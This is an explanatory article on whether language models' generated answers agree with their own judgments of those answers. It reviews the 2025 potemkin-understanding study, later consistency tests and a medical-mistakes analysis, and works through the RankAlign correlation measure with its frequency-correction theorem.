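GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and acknowledged this when asked. Mancoridis and colleagues open their 2025 paper with this example and call the pattern potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A model shows this pattern when it correctly answers questions that would demonstrate understanding in a person, but can't use the concept correctly.

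This could happen because the model has a mistaken but stable idea of the concept, or because it has conflicting ideas that appear in different tasks. In the first case, the model would judge its own bad examples to be good. To distinguish the two cases, Mancoridis and colleagues ran the incoherence test described in the previous section, with 320 items per model.

The table below shows the results next to those of a second, automated procedure. Both published scores are doubled, so the table also gives the undoubled rates at which verdicts conflicted with the request.

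| Model | Incoherence score | Conflicting verdicts | Score in automated procedure | Conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% | 0.46 | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% | 0.36 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% | 0.66 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.86 | 43% |
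| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.50 | 25% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% | 0.66 | 33% |

The average incoherence score was 0.22, but it was 0.11 for the seven models other than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. A score of 0.11 means that about one verdict in 18 conflicted with the request. Scores also varied by subject. Claude 3.5 scored 1.04 on game theory, slightly worse than guessing, but 0.44 on psychological biases. The two lowest scores belong to o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because o1-mini, also a reasoning model, scored worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which isn't one.

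The automated procedure starts with a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them. In a separate query, the same model grades each answer and a version of that answer to which it was told to add a subtle error.

In one case, Claude 3.5 correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a new question, in which someone at a family reunion says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the two people are third cousins, which is right because the brothers' parents are the great-great-grandparents of both. As a validator, however, Claude 3.5 did not accept the answer, so the mistake was in validation rather than in generation, as it was in the rhyme example.

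Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this procedure gives a lower bound on how often a model misunderstands a concept. If the validator rejects an answer that the generator meant to be right, either the answer is wrong or the validator was wrong to reject it. If the validator accepts an answer that should contain an error, either the generator failed to insert one or the validator missed it. Every conflict therefore involves at least one mistake. The procedure doesn't count cases where the generator answers wrongly and the validator approves, so the true rate of mistakes is at least as high as the measured rate.

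The argument shows that the model made a mistake, but the mistake may not come from a misunderstanding. The grading prompt required an answer to be completely correct, including the reasoning, so a strict validator might reject a correct answer because of one loosely worded step. Model-written questions may also be ambiguous, in which case both replies could be reasonable.

The models also rank very differently under the two procedures. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself on 4.5% of examples and non-examples but on 43% of graded answers. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5. With so few models this could be chance, but there is no reason here to expect that a model that rarely contradicts itself on one kind of output will rarely do so on another.

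### Objections to the 2025 study

One objection is that doubling the scores makes them look worse than they are. The automated procedure's average score of 0.62 means that 31% of verdicts conflicted, so by the lower-bound argument, at least 31% of the items involved a mistake, not 62%.

Doubling also distorts a comparison elsewhere in the paper, making classification look like the hardest of three tasks though the models made the fewest errors on it. After a model had correctly defined a concept, Mancoridis and colleagues had it classify examples, generate examples under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. Their table lists failure rates of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.40, but they doubled only the first, because guessing would be right half the time on that task. The models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples and failed 40% of the time on each of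 the other two tasks.

A more serious objection concerns what a correct definition proves. In the formal argument, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant text 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person could have,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

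A person who answers every question in a keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept, so exams that contain keystones work for people. The same exams may not work for models, which might misunderstand the concept in ways people never do.

Mancoridis and colleagues use a single definition as the keystone for each concept. But students often memorize definitions that they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to a related worry by simulating larger keystones, which also require correct classifications. This only modestly raised the share of cases in which a model got ten further questions right. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time on each question would meet it only 35% of the time.

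They also didn't give the tasks to people, though they present some failures as mistakes that people who understood the concepts would not make. Some of the tasks look hard. One is to create a game with a three-by-three table of payoffs, no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse). Many people who can define Pareto optimality would probably make a mistake on this. In another task, three psychologists voted on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the majority's answer was used as the correct label. A model could reasonably disagree with the majority.

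These objections weaken the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways no person would. They weaken the incoherence scores much less, because those scores don't depend on definitions, human performance or outside labels. GPT-4o contradicted about a third of its own requests. The scores can't show whether that rate is unusual, because nobody gave people the same test.

### Twelve tests on ten newer models

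In June 2026, Mancoridis and Hitzig extended this approach to newer models, the latest from late 2025. They drew questions from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. They tested ten models, whose answers yielded 491 concepts and 3,951 scored items.

The twelve tests fall into three groups. In the first, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option is correct, then answers it. In the second, it answers a question with an explanation that is correct, wrong or incomplete, then judges the answer and explanation together. In the third, it writes examples of a concept or lists properties, then checks them. The table shows chance-corrected agreement for two of the models on eleven of the tests, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

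| Family | What the model has to write | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A question whose answer is now "None of the above" | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Multiple choice | A question whose answer is now the previous option | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Explanations | A right answer with a right explanation | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Explanations | A right answer with a wrong explanation | 0.33 | 0.56 |
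| Explanations | A wrong answer with a wrong explanation | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Concepts | An example | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Concepts | A non-example | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Concepts | An example with attributes it has | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Concepts | An example with an attribute it lacks | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Concepts | A list of examples | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Concepts | A list of properties | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Both models almost always recognized their own examples but did much worse on questions they had rewritten. Many of the differences between the models could be due to chance, because the average cell has only about 33 items and the standard errors for Claude Opus 4.5 are mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. The two largest differences, on lists of examples and on wrong answers, are each a little over two standard errors.

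The "None of the above" test produced some of the lowest scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "None of the above" on 77% of the questions it had rewritten to have that answer, and GPT-5.2 did so on about 30%. After correction for chance, their scores were 0.71 and 0.13. GPT-5.2 had answered the original questions correctly, so it didn't simply lack the relevant knowledge. It may have left one of the old options correct, or it may have rewritten the question properly and then answered it wrongly. Judging by the standard errors, each percentage comes from only about 13 questions.

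In another contradiction, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for an example of a concept and attributes that the example has. It gave the six-yard line at a soccer stadium and listed attributes such as being clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. It then denied that the line had all of these attributes. The contradiction may be minor, since it's unclear how often people must look at a line for it to be "frequently observed".

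Newer models were sometimes less consistent than older ones. When asked to give a right answer with a wrong explanation, GPT-4o confirmed every time that it had done so (a score of 1.00), while GPT-5 confirmed this only 47% of the time (a score of −0.05). The difference is more than six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-4o's high scores are surprising, because it had the worst incoherence score in the 2025 study. Endorsement bias, a tendency to answer "yes" too often, could explain both results. It would lower a model's performance in the 2025 test, where half of the consistent answers were "no", but raise it in the ten yes/no tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig, where "yes" always improves the score. The two studies also used different concepts and prompts, and OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o between them, so the reversal doesn't prove that endorsement bias is the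 cause.

### Consistency and medical mistakes

A company might want to use the model that agrees with itself most often, especially if the model has to check its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether more consistent models are also more reliable, using MedMistakes-Validated, a dataset of 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that language models made in conversations with patients. The dataset also records which of several models repeat each mistake in a similar conversation.

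In one case, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness and asked whether it was really anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety, then listed warning signs that would call for emergency care. The clinicians counted this as a mistake because the model should have put the urgent safety instructions first. In another case, a patient's seizures had increased from one a month to one or two a week. The model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow", but the clinicians wanted contact the same day or a visit to an emergency department.

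Each mistake has tags for the medical concepts it involves, and Mancoridis and Hitzig selected 49 of these concepts. For each model and concept, they calculated the share of mistakes that the model repeated. A mistake with k tags counts 1/k toward each concept, so that it counts only once in total. For example, suppose three mistakes involve low blood pressure and have one, two and three tags. If a model repeats the first and third, its score for low blood pressure is

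(1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 0.73.

They then related this score, Y, to two other measures for the same model and concept. One is A, the model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept, which averaged 90%. The other is C, its average chance-corrected agreement over the twelve tests. The statistical model is

expected Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁A + β₂C)).

The coefficient β₂ measures how the log-odds of repeating a mistake change with consistency, holding exam accuracy constant. It would be negative if consistency made models more reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig estimated it at 1.116, so more consistent models repeated more mistakes. If one model repeats half of the mistakes, a model with the same exam accuracy and consistency 0.2 higher would be expected to repeat about 56%.

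The data contain 440 pairs of a model and a concept, but results for the same model tend to resemble each other, as do results for the same concept. An association this strong could therefore arise by chance more easily than it would in 440 independent observations. The p-value (the probability of an association at least this strong if there were really none) is below one in a million when the analysis allows only for similarity within concepts. It rises to 0.036 with two-way clustering, which allows for both kinds of similarity.

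The association disappears within individual models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig gave each model its own baseline rate of mistakes, which leaves only the differences between concepts, the coefficient fell to 0.147 with a p-value of 0.66. If GPT-5 is more consistent about asthma than about epilepsy, for instance, that doesn't help predict which it will make more mistakes on. They therefore present consistency as a way to compare models rather than to find a given model's weak points.

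### Why the medical result is weak evidence

The association exists only between models, so it depends on just nine of them in the medical analysis. Gemini 3 Pro is missing from that analysis because Google discontinued access to that version during the project. The p-value of 0.036 comes from a normal distribution, which is accurate when there are many clusters. With nine, statisticians often use a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom instead, which gives about 0.07. The nine models also aren't independent, since four come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

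The data also don't rule out a moderate effect within models, in either direction. The standard error is 0.334, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8. Consistency for a single model and concept is measured noisily, because each of the twelve tests contributes only one item, and this noise pulls the coefficient toward zero.

Much of the association comes from one test, the one with incomplete explanations. When Mancoridis and Hitzig left it out, the coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.617, and the p-value with two-way clustering rose to 0.236. Leaving out any one of three other tests also raised the p-value above 0.05, though only to between 0.056 and 0.081.

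They suggest that the incomplete-explanation test matters because it resembles the medical mistakes, which often consist of leaving out a warning or a next step. In their account, the test shows whether a model will write an incomplete explanation and then endorse it as complete. A model that does this gets a low consistency score, because the consistent answer is that something is missing. If they are right, models with low consistency scores should make more medical mistakes, but in the data these models make fewer.

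A difference in thoroughness would better explain the direction of the result. A model that tends to give thorough explanations may include every key step even when the prompt tells it to leave one out. Its validator would then correctly find no step missing, which counts as a contradiction. The same thoroughness could lead the model to include more warnings in medical advice. Such a model would have low consistency and make few mistakes, but neither would cause the other. Experts could check this by judging which explanations are actually incomplete.

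Endorsement bias could also produce the association. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would score high on consistency, and it might also accept a patient's suggestion that chest tightness is only anxiety. Dropping one test at a time can't rule this out, because "yes" is still the consistent answer in at least nine of the remaining eleven tests. A better check would use only the two multiple-choice tests, or add yes/no tests in which "no" is the consistent answer.

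The study is observational, so other differences between the models could also explain the result. For example, if a company trains its models to give short answers, that might affect both scores. The mistakes are also a selected set, with few for each concept. In about a third of the model-concept pairs, the score is based on the equivalent of one mistake or less.

In a plain-language summary for the conference where the paper appeared, Mancoridis and Hitzig write that highly self-consistent models are "more vulnerable to repeating systematic mistakes". The evidence for this is suggestive at best. But the more consistent models in this sample were no safer, which is a reason not to choose a medical model by its consistency score.

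### Consistent errors in later studies

As of December 2026, there appeared to be no published generate-then-judge results for models released since mid-2026. Two papers from October 2026 address related questions.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions with known answers, mostly from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it or reordering the options, and measured how often a model's answer stayed the same. This measures consistency across versions of a question rather than between generator and validator, because the models never judged their own answers.

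Only about 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with about 34% of the others. The medical study found the opposite association, but the two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues compared answers to individual questions, while the medical study compared whole models.

Even so, 60% of all wrong answers were highly consistent, because the models answered most questions consistently. In 78% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Keeping only the consistent answers would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. These percentages count the same question once for each kind of change, so a few difficult questions may strongly affect them.

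A second model would miss some of the remaining errors. Both models were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items they both answered. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this number would have been about 45 if the models' errors had been independent.

A validator may also judge its own model's output less accurately than other models' output. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, had versions of ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar look for human rights violations in responses from all four. Judged against human labels, each model was slightly less accurate on its own responses than on the others'. This may be because a model that doesn't recognize something as a violation is more likely both to write it and to overlook it afterward. A generate-then-judge test would count such a mistake as agreement.

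## Comparing probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers

A generate-then-judge test examines only the answer that a model gave, and it reduces the validator's judgment to yes or no. Both steps discard information, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. If a tester asks for a noble gas and the model names helium, the test doesn't measure how the validator would have judged the other six. It also records the same "yes" whether the validator gave "yes" a probability of 51% or 99%.

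*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model's most probable completion of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", but it answers "No" to "Do you think olives are fruit?" A yes/no test would detect this conflict but miss the opposite one, which occurs with poodles. The model accepts that poodles are mammals, but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability as a completion of "A poodle is a kind of". It is more likely to write "dog", so a test of its own answers would probably never include "mammal".

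Such answers matter because developers also use models to judge text from other sources. Taking more samples doesn't always produce them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three open models answer each of about 1,700 questions 1,000 times. Each question had a single right answer, such as the author of a book. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared, yet a classifier trained on the model's internal activity ranked it above every wrong answer the model had given. The classifier reads that activity instead of asking the model for a verdict, so it isn't a validator, but the result shows that even 1,000 samples can miss a right answer that the model has information about.

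### Correlation over many candidate answers

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues therefore start from a fixed list of questions and candidate answers, whether or not the model would have given those answers. They compute two scores for each candidate. The validator's score is the log-odds of "yes":

log(P(yes) / P(no)).

A score of 0 means that both replies are equally probable. If "yes" has a probability of 90% and "no" has the rest, the score is about 2.2, and at 99% it is about 4.6. The generator's score is

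log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word) after the question. The first token usually identifies the answer, but "New York" and "New Orleans" would probably get the same score.

They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the two scores, which measures how closely the points would follow a straight line on a graph. They multiply it by 100, so 100 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no linear relationship. The scores only have to rise and fall together. Requiring them to be equal would be unreasonable, since the generator divides its probability among a huge number of possible texts and the validator mostly chooses between two words.

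The correlation between the generator's and the validator's scores can be high even if the scores are unrelated among right answers and among wrong answers. This happens when both score right answers high and wrong answers low, so that the points form two clusters. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues therefore also calculate the correlation for right answers alone and for wrong answers alone.

They used four tasks. In hypernymy, the model names a category that something belongs to, such as "insect" for a bee. In SWORDS, it replaces a word in a sentence with a synonym. In LAMBADA, it supplies the last word of a passage, and in TriviaQA, it answers trivia questions. The LAMBADA and TriviaQA datasets contain only right answers. The table shows the results for two models before any further training. The final column is the share of the model's own answers that its validator accepted, with no correction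 for endorsement bias.

| Task | Model | Correlation, all candidates | Correlation, right answers only | Own answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | Gemma-2-2B | 76.4 | 54.8 | 92.7% |
| Hypernymy | Llama-3.2-3B | 78.5 | 55.7 | 5.0% |
| SWORDS | Gemma-2-2B | 58.4 | 32.8 | 41.5% |
| SWORDS | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8 | 27.0 | 16.3% |
| LAMBADA | Gemma-2-2B | no wrong answers | 6.1 | 90.5% |
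| LAMBADA | Llama-3.2-3B | no wrong answers | 9.3 | 78.6% |
| TriviaQA | Gemma-2-2B | no wrong answers | 19.4 | 80.9% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | no wrong answers | 13.0 | 3.3% |

On LAMBADA, Gemma-2-2B accepted 90.5% of its own answers, but its generator and validator scores were almost uncorrelated. This is partly because of the dataset. The validator favored "yes" for about 91% of the right answers, and when almost every candidate deserves a yes, its scores have little meaningful variation for the generator's scores to match. The fairest comparison between tasks uses only right answers, and the correlation there is still much higher for hypernymy than for the other tasks.

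Llama-3.2-3B shows the reverse pattern on hypernymy, with a high correlation and an acceptance rate of only 5.0%. A validator that leans toward "no" can produce this result if it still gives better answers higher scores. On TriviaQA, however, the same validator gave "yes" more probability than "no" for every right answer in the dataset but accepted only 3.3% of the model's own answers. Some of those answers were surely wrong, but the rate is so low that the format of the replies may be the cause. Llama-3.2-3B is a base model, which means it wasn't trained to follow instructions, and such models often don't reply with a plain yes or no.

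Like agreement rates, correlations depend on prompt wording. For Gemma-2-2B on hypernymy, four pairs of generating and judging prompts produced correlations of 53.6, 68.4, 76.4 and 78.0. One of the less successful pairs had the generator continue a sentence such as "I love poodles and other", which people could finish in many ways without naming a category.

### A right answer can be improbable

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a paper with the same first author, identified a flaw in this measure. Its example is the question of what to call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right, so a good validator should accept both with near certainty. But a good generator should produce "heart attack" far more often, because most people use that term. The validator and generator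 scores should therefore differ for one of these answers even if the model has no conflicting information about either.

Having several right answers has a similar effect. There are seven noble gases, so a generator that named each equally often would give each a probability of about 14%, while a perfect validator would answer "yes" to each with a probability near 100%. It is also unclear whether a generator should name them equally often, since it could reasonably follow ordinary usage and mention helium far more than oganesson, an artificial element that few people discuss.

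The 2025 measure is especially vulnerable to this problem because it pools candidates from different questions. The sentence about poodles could reasonably end with "dog", "pet", "mammal" or "animal", while the one about bees has fewer reasonable alternatives to "insect". "Mammal" can therefore get a lower generator score than "insect" even if the model is equally certain of both facts.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) reported a related effect in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. They tested 15 methods for estimating a model's confidence, using models from four families and 12,000 factual questions with varying numbers of right answers. As the number of right answers rose, the models were right more often, but the methods gave lower confidence estimates because equally correct replies disagreed with one another.

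Researchers first noticed the problem in multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option, and leave so little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" scores highest. Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

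One remedy is to divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase can then score well despite its low probability, as long as the question makes it much more probable than the neutral phrase does. This method raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, another science set.

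Competition from unlisted answers can't explain every error. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple way to rule it out. Suppose two options have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and all other strings together have 15%. Even if all 15% went to synonyms of the second option, that option would still come second, so competition did not affect the result.

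The same confusion arises in tests of grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message as well as on whether the grammar is right. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. In 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless the sentences being compared had nearly the same message. Matching the messages cancels out their effect on probability. A tester comparing a generator with a validator needs a similar way to cancel out the effect of how often people say an answer.

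### Deriving the corrected relation

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues derive a correction from how the two scores would be related in an ideal speaker, whose answers and judgments come from the same beliefs. Suppose someone asks this speaker a question with a finite list of possible answers, each either right or wrong. Let v be one way of sorting the list, with v(y) = 1 if it counts answer y as right and 0 if it counts y as wrong. One sorting might count only "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as right, and another might add "cardiac arrest". The speaker may be unsure which sorting is correct, so it gives each one a probability p(v), and these probabilities add up to 1.

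As a validator, the speaker accepts y with a probability equal to the total probability of the sortings that count y as right:

p_V(y) = Σ p(v), summed over every v with v(y) = 1.

For the generator, let π(y | v) be the probability that the speaker would say y if v were the correct sorting. The speaker never gives an answer that v counts as wrong, so π(y | v) = 0 whenever v(y) = 0. Among the right answers, the speaker may prefer common words to rare ones. The generator is then a mixture over all the sortings:

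p_G(y) = Σ p(v) π(y | v).

Only sortings with v(y) = 1 contribute to this sum. Let a(y) be the average of π(y | v) over those sortings, weighted by their probabilities. Because the weights add up to p_V(y),

p_G(y) = p_V(y) × a(y).

The generator's probability, p_G, is therefore the product of how likely y is to be right and how often the speaker would say y if it were right. The 2025 measure compares p_G with p_V without separating these two factors.

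To cancel a(y), Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues introduce a second generator, which answers a request for a wrong answer. Let π′(y | v) be the probability that the speaker offers y as a wrong answer if v is the correct sorting. This is zero whenever v counts y as right, so only the sortings with v(y) = 0 contribute. Their total probability is 1 − p_V(y). If b(y) is the weighted average of π′(y | v) over them,

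p_G′(y) = (1 − p_V(y)) × b(y).

Dividing the equation for p_G by the one for p_G′ and rearranging gives the theorem:

p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = (p_G(y) / p_G′(y)) × r(y), where r(y) = b(y) / a(y).

The left side is the validator's odds of "yes". The theorem requires p_V(y) to be strictly between 0 and 1, and the division also requires the speaker to have a nonzero probability of producing y in reply to each request.

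For example, suppose a speaker is 80% sure that xenon is a noble gas. If it is one, the speaker names it 5% of the time when asked for a noble gas. If it isn't, the speaker names it 5% of the time when asked for something that is not a noble gas. Then p_G is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and p_G′ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Their ratio is 4, which equals the odds of 0.8 to 0.2. The 5% cancels, so it doesn't matter that xenon is a rare answer.

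The next table applies the theorem to the heart question with invented numbers, assuming that r = 1.

| Answer | p_G, when asked for a right answer | p_G′, when asked for a wrong answer | p_G / p_G′ | Implied p_V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.60 | 0.006 | 100 | 99% |
| Myocardial infarction | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 100 | 99% |
| Stroke | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 9% |

The raw generator score can't separate "myocardial infarction" from "stroke", because both have a probability of 0.03. The medical term is right but rare, while "stroke" is a common word that is probably wrong. Dividing by p_G′ separates them and puts the two right answers level. On a logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction, and the corrected generator score is

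log p_G(y) − log p_G′(y).

### The term that nobody can observe

The corrected score equals the validator's log-odds only if r = 1, meaning the speaker would say y as a right answer when it is right as often as it would say y as a wrong answer when it is wrong. Nobody can measure r in a language model, because it is defined using averages over every possible sorting of the answers. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues argue that r should be close to 1 if a word's frequency affects both requests equally.

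Taken literally, r = 1 is implausible for the heart question. The invented numbers would then imply that a speaker who thought "heart attack" was wrong would choose it about 61% of the time when asked for a wrong answer. With thousands of wrong answers to choose from, nobody would favor one so strongly. In general, r should be well below 1 for questions with few right answers and many wrong ones.

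A correlation calculated within one question doesn't require r to be 1. If r is 0.01 for every answer to a question, ignoring it shifts all the corrected scores by the same amount, and the correlation stays the same. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues calculate correlations within each question and then average them. The correction causes problems when r differs between answers to the same question.

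A model asked for a wrong answer could easily choose an absurd one, such as "banana", and avoid tempting mistakes such as "stroke". If p_G′ for "stroke" were 0.003 instead of 0.30, the ratio would be 10, and someone who assumed r = 1 would infer that the validator should accept "stroke" with probability 91%.

### How much of the gap the correction removes

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues estimate p_G′ in two ways. The first uses a negative prompt, which asks the model for an incorrect answer. They expect this to be less accurate than asking for a right answer, because developers rarely train models to give wrong ones. The second uses the probability the model gives the text without any question. This unconditional correction takes less computation and resembles the 2021 remedy, but the theorem doesn't justify it directly.

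They applied both corrections to models before training them for consistency. They tested Gemma-2-9b-it on IFEval, where the model follows instructions with checkable requirements, and on hyponymy, where it names a member of a category such as furniture. They tested the larger Gemma-4-31b-it on HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises. The table shows the average correlation with the validator's log-odds, again multiplied by 100.

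| Generator score | IFEval | HumanEval | Hyponymy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 16.3 | 34.1 | 31.5 |
| Unconditional correction | 44.0 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| Negative prompt | 25.3 | 38.5 | 48.0 |

The better correction leaves most of the gap on every task. Measured as the distance from a perfect correlation of 100, the gap shrinks by about a third on IFEval, about a quarter on hyponymy and 7% on HumanEval. Even at a correlation of 44.0, a straight line accounts for only about 19% of the variation in the validator's scores.

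The unconditional correction lowered the correlation on HumanEval from 34.1 to 22.4, although Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues write that both corrections improve it on all tasks. The drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the negative prompt's 4.4-point gain on HumanEval could be. A tester who doesn't know in advance which correction suits a task could therefore make the measurement worse.

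The effect can be large. In one IFEval prompt, the task is to turn a sentence about uncomfortable boots into an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. Across the candidate emails, the correlation between the raw generator score and the validator's log-odds was −24. Short, generic emails with too few placeholders got high generator scores. The unconditional correction raised the correlation to 64.

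Length may explain much of this. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum of one term per token, each zero or negative, so longer texts usually score lower. An email with ten placeholders tends to be longer than one with three. Subtracting the text's unconditional score removes much of the length penalty, along with the penalty for rare words. The correction would still be useful, but the improvement on long texts doesn't come only from adjusting for how often people say something.

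The size of the IFEval gain is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports a correlation of 35.5 for the same untrained model on IFEval, apparently with the same correction. The lower figure may come from the 20 prompts that Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing.

They also used AUROC to measure how well the generator's score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. Both corrections raised the AUROC on every task. On IFEval, the unconditional correction raised it from 57.5% to 81.0%.

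On HumanEval, the same correction raised it from 65.7% to 72.9%, even though agreement with the validator fell. The dataset's design may be responsible. To include improbable right answers, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues changed the variable names in all the correct programs to capital letters, which is unusual in Python. A correction that gives extra credit for unusual text would therefore separate right programs from wrong ones here, even if it reflected nothing about what the code does. A better test would also put the variable names in some wrong programs in capital letters.

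These results can't show how much of the gap measured in 2025 was due to frequency. The 2026 study used other tasks and mostly larger models, and it calculated correlations within questions instead of across them. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues could not apply their method directly to the 2025 datasets because most questions in them have only a few candidate answers.

### Which gaps are contradictions

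Part of the theory gives a test that doesn't depend on r. Since p_G(y) = p_V(y) × a(y), and a(y) is an average of probabilities and so can't exceed 1,

p_G(y) ≤ p_V(y).

An ideal speaker never gives an answer more often than it would accept that answer. If a model gives an answer 90% of the time but accepts it only 10% of the time, it contradicts itself, because no set of beliefs could produce both numbers, however common the answer is. But a model can be consistent if it accepts an answer more often than it gives it. For example, it may almost always accept "myocardial infarction" but rarely say it, or accept "mammal" for poodles but usually write "dog".

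The inequality also affects how to interpret the yes/no tests. Suppose a question has one right answer and the model is unsure, giving 30% to its best guess and less to each alternative. It has to answer, so it offers its best guess. The validator then gives "yes" a probability of 30%, so its most probable reply is "no". One of the two replies must be wrong, but both reflect the same uncertainty. The olive example could be such a case, depending on how probable "fruit" was. ChatGPT's rejection of 7+8=15 probably wasn't, because a model that can do simple sums should give 15 a probability close to 100%.

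A tester who wants to distinguish a poor guess from a contradiction therefore needs the probabilities, or enough repeated samples to estimate them. This is difficult for long answers, such as emails. Any particular email has a tiny probability, so p_G will almost never exceed p_V, and passing the test means very little.

The theory also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, which isn't true of many categories. In the hyponymy task, the furniture lists run from typical items, such as a table, to less typical ones, such as a lamp, so Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues had to choose a cutoff. If a validator accepts "lamp" with a probability of 50%, this may reflect a borderline case, but the theorem treats it as doubt about a definite fact. Olives pose the same problem, since botanists class them as fruits but most cooks don't.

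A language model may not have one coherent set of beliefs for its two scores to reflect. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, then trained them further on the same sentences with the answers replaced. When generating, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when validating, they tended to accept both. Davidson and colleagues call this a multi-verse state, and attribute it to the lack of training text stating that the old answer was no longer right.

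A validator can accept both answers without contradiction if both can be right, as when a disease has two cures. But if a question can have only one right answer, any sorting of answers into right and wrong counts at most one as right, so the probabilities of acceptance can't consistently add up to more than 100%. A validator that accepts the old and new answers with a probability of 90% each is therefore inconsistent, and no correction for frequency can fix that. The model would still pass a generate-then-judge test, because the generator gives the new answer and the validator accepts it. The tester would find the inconsistency only by also asking the validator about the old answer, which the model no longer gives.

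## Why producing and judging come apart

Researchers seem to disagree about whether language models find it harder to produce text or to judge it. West and colleagues found that models often wrote better than people but were worse at picking the right option from a list. Yet developers improve models by having them write many answers, judge those answers and train on the ones they approve. This helps only if the judgments contain information that a typical answer lacks.

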